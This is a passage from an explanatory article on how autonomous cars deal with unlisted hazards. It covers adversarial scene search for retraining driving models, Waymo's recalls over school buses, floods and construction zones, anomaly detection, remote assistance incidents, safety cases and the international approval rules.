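where the camera features are the numbers that the original model computes from its images, and w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each term. The program could then calculate directly which change in the other vehicle's steering or speed would bring a collision closer.

A search like this tends to find the same crash repeatedly. To prevent that, the program sorted its results into a grid of 25 cells by the angle and timing of the approach, and kept the closest encounter in each cell. It then searched for an escape path for the car. The team discarded 15% of the scenes, treating the crash as unavoidable because no path stayed 4 metres clear of the other vehicle after a one-second reaction delay. For the rest, the team used the escape path as the correct answer in training.

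Finally, the team turned 50 scenes per model into video and mixed them with ordinary driving. They retrained only the planning part of each model, because the models had nearly always detected the other vehicle before hitting it. Searching for the scenes and making the video took about 100 processor-hours per model. The team estimates that using video throughout the search would have taken about 4,300.

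The table compares these scenes with other sets of 50. It gives collision rates in the closed-loop NeuroNCAP test.

| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The car recovers from a disturbed path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Hand-scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Vehicles that pass close to the car, aimed at no particular model | 19.1% | 38.8% |
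| Scenes aimed at the other model | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes aimed at this model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The hand-scripted scenes should have had an advantage, because stationary and oncoming vehicles are two of the test's three types of danger. They helped SparseDrive a good deal but DiffusionDrive very little. When the team replaced the answers in the scripted scenes with their own computed escapes, DiffusionDrive's rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%, so the answers account for about 3.5 of the 15 percentage points between scripted and targeted scenes. Braking as hard as possible in every scripted scene did almost as well, at 33.1%, which fits the idea that a few responses can cover many hazards. However, these scenes had only one dangerous vehicle and no cross traffic, so stopping was nearly always safe.

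The repair barely worsened planning on ordinary recordings. Neither model's planned paths collided more often, and their average distance from the human driver's path grew by at most 6 centimetres.

The scenes transferred poorly between models, which should worry companies. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points when it trained on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 when it trained on SparseDrive's. If this holds more widely, a company that replaces its driving model cannot rely on old failures to repair the new one, and will have to search for the new model's weaknesses. So far the evidence covers two research models and one simulator.

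### Whether variations reach unknown kinds

The search found six types of attack that nobody had specified, including cut-ins, head-on approaches and sharp braking in front of the car. Against DiffusionDrive, it found mostly cut-ins and almost no head-on approaches. After training on those scenes, DiffusionDrive's score against oncoming vehicles still rose from 3.22 to 3.86 out of 5. SparseDrive, whose scenes did include head-on approaches, improved only from 3.69 to 4.01. DiffusionDrive had more room to improve, but training on cut-ins apparently also helped it handle oncoming vehicles.

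That is encouraging evidence of generalisation from one kind of vehicle hazard to another. Every scene contained a single hostile vehicle, with no pedestrian or cyclist in danger, so the search could not have discovered a wagon or an elderly person who had fallen. The program explored angles, timings and speeds because the team had made those adjustable. Even within those limits, the search probably overlooked many attacks that would have worked, because the copied planner missed about half of DiffusionDrive's real collisions on ordinary recordings.

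Variations can also miss a fault that a small change to the scene would expose. PlanT 2.0, for example, could handle a construction site only if the site had traffic cones. A company could generate thousands of versions of the site with cones, in rain, fog and darkness, without discovering this. It would have to change or remove the cones, and it would not know that the model depended on them.

### A hazard that everybody knew

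School buses are a harder test of adding hazards after a failure, because they are already a very well-known hazard. When a US school bus stops for children to get on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Blad reports that all 50 states require drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, though the rules for wider roads vary.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after a news report of the incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar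 incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo later gave its explanation in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

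On this account, school buses were already on Waymo's list. There was one reason to stay and another to move, each sensible on its own, and the software prioritised the wrong one. The fault came from an update to a different part of the system, which is the kind of fault the test for new faults is supposed to catch.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that made its cars prioritise staying stopped for a bus over moving out of its way. The company knew of 12 police citations for the earlier behaviour and no collisions.

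The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and they kept recording violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had followed, and demanded that the cars stop operating during the hours when buses carry pupils. Some of those five cars may still have had the old software, since the installation took until 17 November, but that does not explain later violations.

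Four days after the lawyer's letter, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the district had documented. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she also asked whether Waymo had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The remedy it described was the November update, so the recall added no further software.

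The district also helped Waymo collect data. In early December, it provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The district's transport director said there were "another two or three violations" after that. By mid-January 2026, the total in Austin had reached 24. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them, on 12 January, in which a car that had stopped correctly drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

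### Why the fix may have fallen short

Koopman doubts Waymo's explanation in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He writes that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, so it cannot have stopped first and then moved on to make way. He adds that a bus with its stop arm out isn't about to leave, so the car has no reason to clear a path for it. If he is right, there was more than one fault, and fixing the one Waymo described would have left the others in place. He was working from public videos, though, without the cars' own records.

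Two details support him. Waymo told an Austin television station that it had gathered data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would be useful if the cars had trouble recognising active signals, but not if they only ranked two goals in the wrong order. The car on 12 January also had to ask whether the signals were active. The recall notice doesn't mention trouble recognising them, but it does say that the update included other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

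Koopman also speculates about a deeper cause. He suspects that Waymo had recently moved towards end-to-end machine learning, and he had long predicted that such systems would drive better in ordinary conditions but be "unruly" when engineers tried to remove faults in edge cases. The idea is plausible, because an end-to-end model has no line of code about school buses for an engineer to correct. But nobody outside Waymo has established that the company made this change, or that it caused the trouble. DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive are both end-to-end models, and 50 scenes were enough to fix a good part of their faults with little harm to the rest of their driving. That was in a simulator, and half the original collisions remained, so the result is evidence only against a strong version of Koopman's idea.

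Whatever the cause, he thinks Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it had a proven fix. It could have kept its cars away from bus stops at the scheduled times, which school districts publish, or had them treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. The second option would make cars wait behind some empty buses, but they would not need to recognise the buses' lights.

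### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the query number as RQ26006. The agency wants to know whether the November 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix was inadequate.

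A fix can also look less effective than it was if most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished installing the fix. Nearly a year, including about nine months of school, passed between then and the query. If 40 incidents came before the fix and 60 after, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to fewer than 7 per school month. That would be a substantial improvement, but still a poor result for a fix meant to end the problem.

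Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times. The lack of citations is meaningful in Austin, where every bus has cameras. Elsewhere, a violation produces no citation unless a camera or police officer is nearby, and the first failure that Waymo identified did not lead to one. If the problem has been fixed since March, the repair still took about four months longer than Waymo first thought.

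On Koopman's figures, Waymo's cars appear to be worse than human drivers around school buses, although the company's chief safety officer said in January that they were better. Koopman divides the 24 violations in Austin by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get 12%, and estimates that the figure for human drivers is nearer 1%. But each robotaxi drives about 1,000 miles a week, based on NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and roughly 2,000 cars. That is over four times as much as someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Adjusting for mileage reduces the difference from twelvefold to about threefold, still in favour of the humans. Both estimates are crude because neither accounts for how many stopped buses each group met.

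Koopman also concludes that people are easier to train, because about 98% of the drivers who got a citation in Austin did not get a second one that semester. This is weak evidence. If only about 1% of drivers get a citation in a semester, nearly all drivers with one citation would avoid a second even if the first had taught them nothing.

### Detecting a hazard and responding to it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40-mph road in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles in May because its cars might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

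These cars had a representation of flooding, and their response would have been right for a large puddle. The hard part is judging depth, because a sensor that detects only the surface of muddy water cannot measure it directly. Stopping for every puddle on a fast road would also be dangerous, since the drivers behind may not expect it.

As an immediate remedy, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes on the day of the incident to restrict where and when its cars could drive, making them less likely to meet a flooded fast road. This did not change how a car responds to a flood. Such restrictions work quickly and need no retraining, but they depend on forecasting where water will collect. When Waymo filed the recall, it was still developing the final remedy, which the company said would include "additional software safeguards", according to Transport Topics.

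Waymo recalled its cars because some had failed to recognise freeway construction zones or respond to them correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising closures. Despite these changes, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction on 18 May. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

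| Recall | Did the car detect the hazard? | What the car did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Yes, according to Waymo, but Koopman's account leaves this in doubt | Slowed or stopped, then drove on | Staying put takes priority over making way |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Yes | Slowed but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive, with software to follow |
| Freeway construction, July 2026 | Not always | Entered at speed | Better recognition, higher priority and lower speed |

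Advice to add a missing hazard to a car's software assumes that the software has no representation of it. In these recalls, the cars often had one but lacked a suitable response, or had the response but ranked it below another. Adding more rules can make the ranking harder, because any two rules may call for opposite actions. Twenty rules form 190 pairs and 40 rules form 780, so a company that keeps adding rules has to test far more than the rule it has just written.

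Under the construction remedy, the car now slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, even if it is not certain. A false alarm usually delays the passenger only slightly, although slowing down in fast freeway traffic has its own risks.

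## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and asking a person

Waymo's construction remedy slows a car before its software is certain what is ahead. If a car could detect its own uncertainty in any scene, it could slow down or ask a person for help without anyone having listed the hazard in advance.

People sometimes slow down because a scene seems odd, even when they don't know what the hazard is. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something about the scene felt risky. The dog was up on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash.

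### Measuring unfamiliarity

One way to measure how unfamiliar a scene is is by its distance from the training data. The software stores a vector for each training scene, measures how far the new scene's vector is from the nearest stored one, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using recordings of ordinary scenes that the network did not train on. If they will accept an alarm in 0.1% of ordinary scenes, they choose the distance that only 0.1% of the recorded scenes exceed. This controls the rate of false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on how many hazards the detector misses.

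A frozen road would probably trigger an alarm in a car trained only on dry and wet roads, but a damp road might not. A cat that bolts into the road could also pass as familiar, because its vector may be very close to that of a cat sitting by the kerb.

Another measure is disagreement among several models. Engineers train, say, five models on the same recordings from different random starting points. Training pushes all five towards the same answer in familiar scenes, but nothing does so in unfamiliar ones. The software can calculate the disagreement as

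U = (1/M) Σ (xₘ − x̄)²,

where M is the number of models, xₘ is the distance at which model m plans to stop, and x̄ is the average of those distances. If five models plan to stop after 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres, U is 2. If they plan to stop after 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 metres, U is 274, and the car should be cautious. However, models with the same training can also make the same mistake. All four of the best models in *Fail2Drive* failed when a wall blocked the road, so agreement among models is not proof of safety.

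The car can also use a vision-language model to check whether anything in the scene is unusual. Such a model might flag a person holding a stop sign, even though people and stop signs are both common, because it has learned from text which combinations are strange. But it may be slow or describe things that are not there.

The wording of the question matters too. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, leave out dangers they would otherwise report. It applies this to driving, where a model set to track lanes and the vehicle ahead may underreport anything else. The model should therefore be given an open question about the scene as well as the specific questions the car's planner needs answered.

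### Confident errors

It might seem simpler to use the confidence that a network already reports for each label. A typical classifier gives each class a score z and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of class i = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier knows only prams, bicycles and shopping trolleys, and gives a child's wagon scores of 6, 2 and 1 for those classes. The softmax formula converts these scores into 98% confidence that the wagon is a pram. Softmax compares the known classes only with one another, so a high percentage does not rule out that the object belongs to none of them.

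Koopman says that machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases, and that getting a car to recognise when it needs help is "far from a solved problem". Some promising methods are still at an early stage of research. *AD4AD* (2026) compares eight detectors on AnoVox, a dataset made for finding anomalies on the road, and describes this as the first systematic evaluation of such methods for driving. The detectors train only on normal images and then mark any part of a new image that differs from them, so they need no labelled hazards. So far they have mainly been used for factory inspection and medical imaging. The parts inspected in a factory are nearly identical, but almost every street contains something new and harmless that a detector might mark, such as an oddly painted house.

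A detector of strange objects would also miss a dangerous situation made up of ordinary objects. DiffusionDrive, for example, nearly always detected the other vehicle before hitting it. The vehicle itself was ordinary, so only its movement or uncertainty about the plan could have triggered an alarm.

### Missed hazards and needless stops

Any detector needs a threshold, and an invented example shows the trade-off in choosing one. Assume that a car meets a million scenes in 100,000 miles, and that 100 of them are hazards it would handle badly without an alarm. The detector scores each scene for unfamiliarity. The scores for ordinary scenes form a bell curve around 0 and those for the hazards form one around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

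| Alarm threshold | Hazards missed, out of 100 | Needless alarms | Average distance between alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About 22,700 | 4.4 miles |
| 3 | 50 | About 1,350 | 71 miles |
| 4 | 84 | About 32 | 2,100 miles |

With a threshold of 3, the car misses half the hazards, and 27 of every 28 alarms are needless. The detector is not especially bad, but ordinary scenes outnumber hazards by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on ordinary scenes produces most of the alarms.

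Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Engineers need a better detector to reduce both. If it scored hazards around 5 instead of 3, a threshold of 3 would miss about two of them, with no increase in needless alarms.

The right threshold also depends on what an alarm makes the car do. An engineer can accept many alarms if the car only slows slightly, but very few if it brakes hard in front of a truck.

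### After the alarm

Slowing down is the mildest response and gives the sensors more time. If that isn't enough, the car can come to a stable stop where the risk of a crash is low, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. In 2026, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, states that several companies said their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach a person in time.

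Stopping in a traffic lane is less safe. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it instead pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 might fit better. On his view, some of today's robotaxis may not fully qualify as autonomous vehicles.

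The car can also call remote assistance. The Society of Automotive Engineers' definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), covers information or advice from a remote person when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. The person might answer a question or mark points for the car to drive through, but the car still steers and brakes. In teleoperation, the remote person drives. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it does not use remote driving. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some of Waymo's US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but have done so only in training.

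Remote help is too slow for sudden hazards. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds. If a wagon rolls out from between parked cars, the car must brake by itself, and a person can only help it decide how to continue once it has stopped.

Even a stationary car can receive an answer that is out of date. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 15 metres of their starting point after ten seconds. *LAVQA* (2025) describes a system in which the car sends an assistant a question such as "Is the gap sufficient to turn?" and marks the areas that could become dangerous during the delay, enlarging them as time passes. In the paper's own evaluation, the system cut the collision rate by a factor of 8.9.

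### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman considers remote assistance reasonable if it is safe, and says its safety depends on four conditions:

1. The car knows when to ask for help.
2. The assistant understands the scene, including relevant events before the request.
3. The assistant has enough time and control to resolve the problem.
4. Training, monitoring and other safeguards keep the assistant's own dangerous errors rare enough.

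A live view may not be enough to understand the scene. If a pedestrian is on the ground, the assistant may need to find out whether the car struck them or they tripped. The view also may not show a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back, or something under its wheels.

These conditions are better for judging cases where the car can stop and wait than cases where it must react at once. A car has no time to ask anyone about a child who runs out in front of it, so Koopman goes too far in saying that every incident in the news comes from a failure of one of these conditions.

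### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and a fourth vehicle passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms and the vehicle behind it followed, without a crash.

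The car recognised that it needed help, and for a short time it behaved better than the drivers around it. The assistant had enough time, because the car could safely have stayed where it was. The first error occurred when the assistant misunderstood the scene, and the NTSB has not yet determined why.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driver's licence or received old images over a slow connection. Neither seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas staff could work without a US licence. The median one-way delay to Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and the bus had been stationary for much longer than that.

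The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean either that it was another kind of vehicle or that its lights were off. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that companies must formalise remote guidance so that cars can interpret it without ambiguity. The questions people receive also need to be unambiguous.

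Nothing stopped the car in Austin from acting on the assistant's error. All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said its system could reject suggestions. But the car had asked for help because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for overruling a wrong answer about them. Koopman makes the same point about a car that asks whether a traffic light is red.

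Waymo could guard against such errors by requiring two assistants to answer "No" before a car passes a possible school bus. A single "Yes" would keep the car waiting. If each assistant wrongly answered "No" 1% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller because both would be looking at the same images, but waiting longer beside a bus does little harm.

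### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared for this hazard by having its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car also sends a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

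Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Assistants took longer to reply, and some cars waited at the dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

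Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The larger number is a count of stops, as a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest ended when someone retrieved the car.

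Even so, at least three of the stalled cars hindered emergency services, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

The number of dark signals alone does not explain the backlog. Suppose Waymo had 70 assistants on duty, its figure for the following February, and its cars had asked about each of the 7,000 signals once. Over 11 hours, each assistant would have averaged one request every six or seven minutes. The requests must have bunched together, taken a long time to answer or reached the assistants inefficiently, and the assistants also had other cities to serve. Waymo blames a concentrated spike in requests. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have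 made the delays worse, and he noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Blocking can lengthen the queue, because the blocked cars may then need help too.

Human drivers react in different ways at a junction darkened by a power cut, but Koopman says in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, "Computer drivers all react the same way." If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars handle the power cut correctly, the other 20 fail to do so at the same time. A company that hires enough assistants for an average day will not have enough when one event affects hundreds of cars.

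In Koopman's terms, the assistants did not have enough time. The cars asked for help, but apparently more often than they needed it. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and can now mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there ask less often. Raising the threshold for asking should prevent many needless stops, at the risk that a car will proceed through a junction where it should have asked. KQED mentions another traffic breakdown involving Waymo's cars on 4 July 2026 but does not give the cause, so it is unclear whether these changes fell short.

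### How often the cars ask

Outsiders don't know how often autonomous vehicles need help, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked refused to say. An earlier letter from his office cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements, in which the driving system hands over control, in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different things, and both are old.

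Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how often its cars can ask a person for help. In February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant worked. If a request takes a minute to answer, the assistants could handle at most one every 5.7 miles, though the actual rate could be a hundred times lower.

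A detector's threshold also affects how many assistants a company needs. In the same invented example, a threshold of 3 would send each assistant about five requests an hour. A threshold of 2 would send 78, leaving 46 seconds per request with no breaks. A company with a poor detector must therefore hire many more assistants or let its cars miss more hazards.

### A concession or a division of work

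Koopman thinks the use of remote assistants shows that the industry has "already admitted defeat" on handling every edge case autonomously. He also thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without these assistants, except within very narrow limits. Their use supports part of the original argument, because companies do not trust their cars to handle everything alone and rely on people for the common sense the cars lack.

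But remote assistance also undermines the argument's conclusion that people must supply every hazard in advance. A remote assistant can judge a strange scene when it appears, even if nobody listed it beforehand. The car only has to recognise when to ask, which is itself difficult.

How much the companies have conceded depends on what the assistants contribute. By Waymo's account, the cars in San Francisco were requesting confirmation of a response they already had. In Austin, the car depended on the assistant's answer. Companies could clarify this by publishing how often cars request help and how often an assistant's answer changes what the car does.

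Dividing the work between cars and people makes sense when the car can wait safely. If an elderly person has fallen in the road, the car can stop, and an assistant can call for help or decide whether there is a safe way round. But the car still has to detect the person and stop before it reaches them. If a dog is about to follow a cat into the road, the danger will be over before an assistant can answer.

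## Judging safety without a complete list

A car that follows general rules, learns from recordings and asks people for help may still not be safe enough to drive among children, dogs and cyclists. Companies and regulators have to judge this while many hazards are still unknown. They use three kinds of evidence: tests on written scenarios, a structured argument called a safety case, and the record of crashes on public roads.

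### Testing against a catalogue

Engineers collect scenarios from crash reports, driving logs and their own guesses about what could go wrong. They can also ask the public. Autocar's *Under the skin* reports that in early 2021, a British project called D-Risk invited drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to send in strange near misses. One driver had swerved to avoid a cow and then nearly hit a table in the fast lane. The project also accepted plausible invented stories, and it planned to use the collection in a virtual driving test. Engineers can turn each story into many tests by varying details such as the car's speed and the distance between the cow and the table.

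ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), also known as ISO 34502, is a standard for using scenarios to evaluate a driving system during development. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the way people interact with the system. It could therefore cover a table in the fast lane, but not a wagon on a residential street.

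ISO 21448, the standard that relies on a growing catalogue, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Car handles it safely | Car handles it unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian at a crossing, in a test the car passed | A fallen senior whom the detector missed in a test |
| Unknown | A wagon that nobody listed, but for which the car would brake | A dog behind a cat, if nobody listed it and the car would not slow down |

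In *Fail2Drive*, trained models completed many routes with changes they had not trained on. This is evidence against the original argument, which implies that no scenario is both unknown and safe. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 still cannot rule out unknown unsafe scenarios, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Passing every test in a catalogue is weak evidence about that remaining risk, and sometimes even about the listed hazards, because a detector's success may depend on the background. Koopman showed examples from his team's tests in which software missed a real cyclist, and he asked whether it would pass a "vision test" for bicyclists. In another example, the software missed a person next to a light pole. A car with that flaw could pass a catalogue's pedestrian scenarios because none of them included a light pole.

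A company can also train its car on a published catalogue of test scenarios until the car passes, without making it much better at handling other situations. An examiner can make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them after each use.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills the roads with traffic meant to behave like real traffic, instead of running a fixed list of scenarios. Its developers tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and gave it the exact positions of everything nearby. In about 6,000 runs, the software crashed once every 240 miles on average, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. A list of scenarios alone cannot produce a crash rate, because it does not include how often each scenario occurs. However, the simulated rate is reliable only if the simulated traffic is realistic, and the test misses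 any hazard the simulator never generates, such as a child pulling a wagon.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. For example, a company might claim that its car protects children who come out from behind parked vehicles at least as well as a careful driver would. This could depend on three narrower claims:

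1. The sensors detect anything the size of a small child as soon as it emerges.
2. The car drives slowly enough where children are likely to emerge.
3. The brakes stop the car within the distance the software assumes.

Track tests could support the first and third claims, and maps of schools could support the second. The argument would also cover a child with a wagon, although nobody listed wagons as a hazard. A reviewer can challenge each step, for example by asking who updates the map when a school changes its hours.

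UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman was its main author. It gives companies long lists of things to consider but sets no pass mark for driving tests. Once a vehicle is released, the standard also has companies track measurements that could reveal a false assumption, so the safety case doesn't depend on the lists being complete.

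The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence. The case can look thorough and still rest on a false assumption. Waymo uses a safety case to support its process for approving new software, but that process did not stop the update that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. An independent reviewer might have found the fault, but only if they had thought to ask how the update affected school buses.

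### What the approval rules require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it is sold, such as the EU and Britain. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

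Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft…*. Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), and their simulators must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving.

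The UN rules do include some lists. An annex to the draft regulation listed the behaviours of animals in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users", and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. A separate proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add animals to the examples of what a car may encounter in a test scenario. These entries should stop manufacturers from overlooking dogs, but they are only examples, and manufacturers still have to consider hazards that aren't listed, such as whatever a dog might be chasing.

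The UN sent Regulation No. 185 to governments on 30 July 2026, and the underlying agreement gives them six months to object. It will then apply to every party that has not objected or opted out, as the United Nations (2026) notice explains. The global regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). In late 2026, national rules therefore still mattered more:

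- **European Union.** A 2022 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It gives a minimum set of traffic scenarios and has manufacturers derive others from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.
- **Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves much of the detail to later rules. Gardner (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to pave the way for deployment there.
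- **United States.** No federal agency approves driving software before release. NHTSA requires crash reports and can seek a recall when it finds a defect. In October 2026, it gave the UN working group a document whose possible chapters included safety cases, work zones and behavioural competencies, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).
- **China.** Since 2023, ministries have admitted vehicles through a pilot programme that combines testing with limits on where the vehicles may drive.

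None of these rules requires a complete list of hazards. A regulator could not enforce such a requirement, because it would need its own complete list to know what the company had left out.

### How many miles without a death

A safety record from public roads doesn't depend on a list of hazards, because the cars meet whatever hazards occur in real traffic. But deaths are so rare that even a very long record may contain few or none.

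Suppose fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is

e^(−rN).

If r is high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising. The chance equals 5% when rN is about 3, so a company with no fatal crash in N miles can put a 95% upper limit on its rate:

r ≤ 3/N.

If a fleet has driven without a death, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than three divided by the miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

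A precise estimate takes much longer. To measure a rate to within 20%, a company would have to record about 96 deaths, because the margin of error after n deaths is roughly 1.96/√n. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the abstract of the RAND study, which concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly the distance in RAND's example. By its figures, it had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, regardless of fault. The upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all were. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for these cars, because it includes freeways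 and rural roads.

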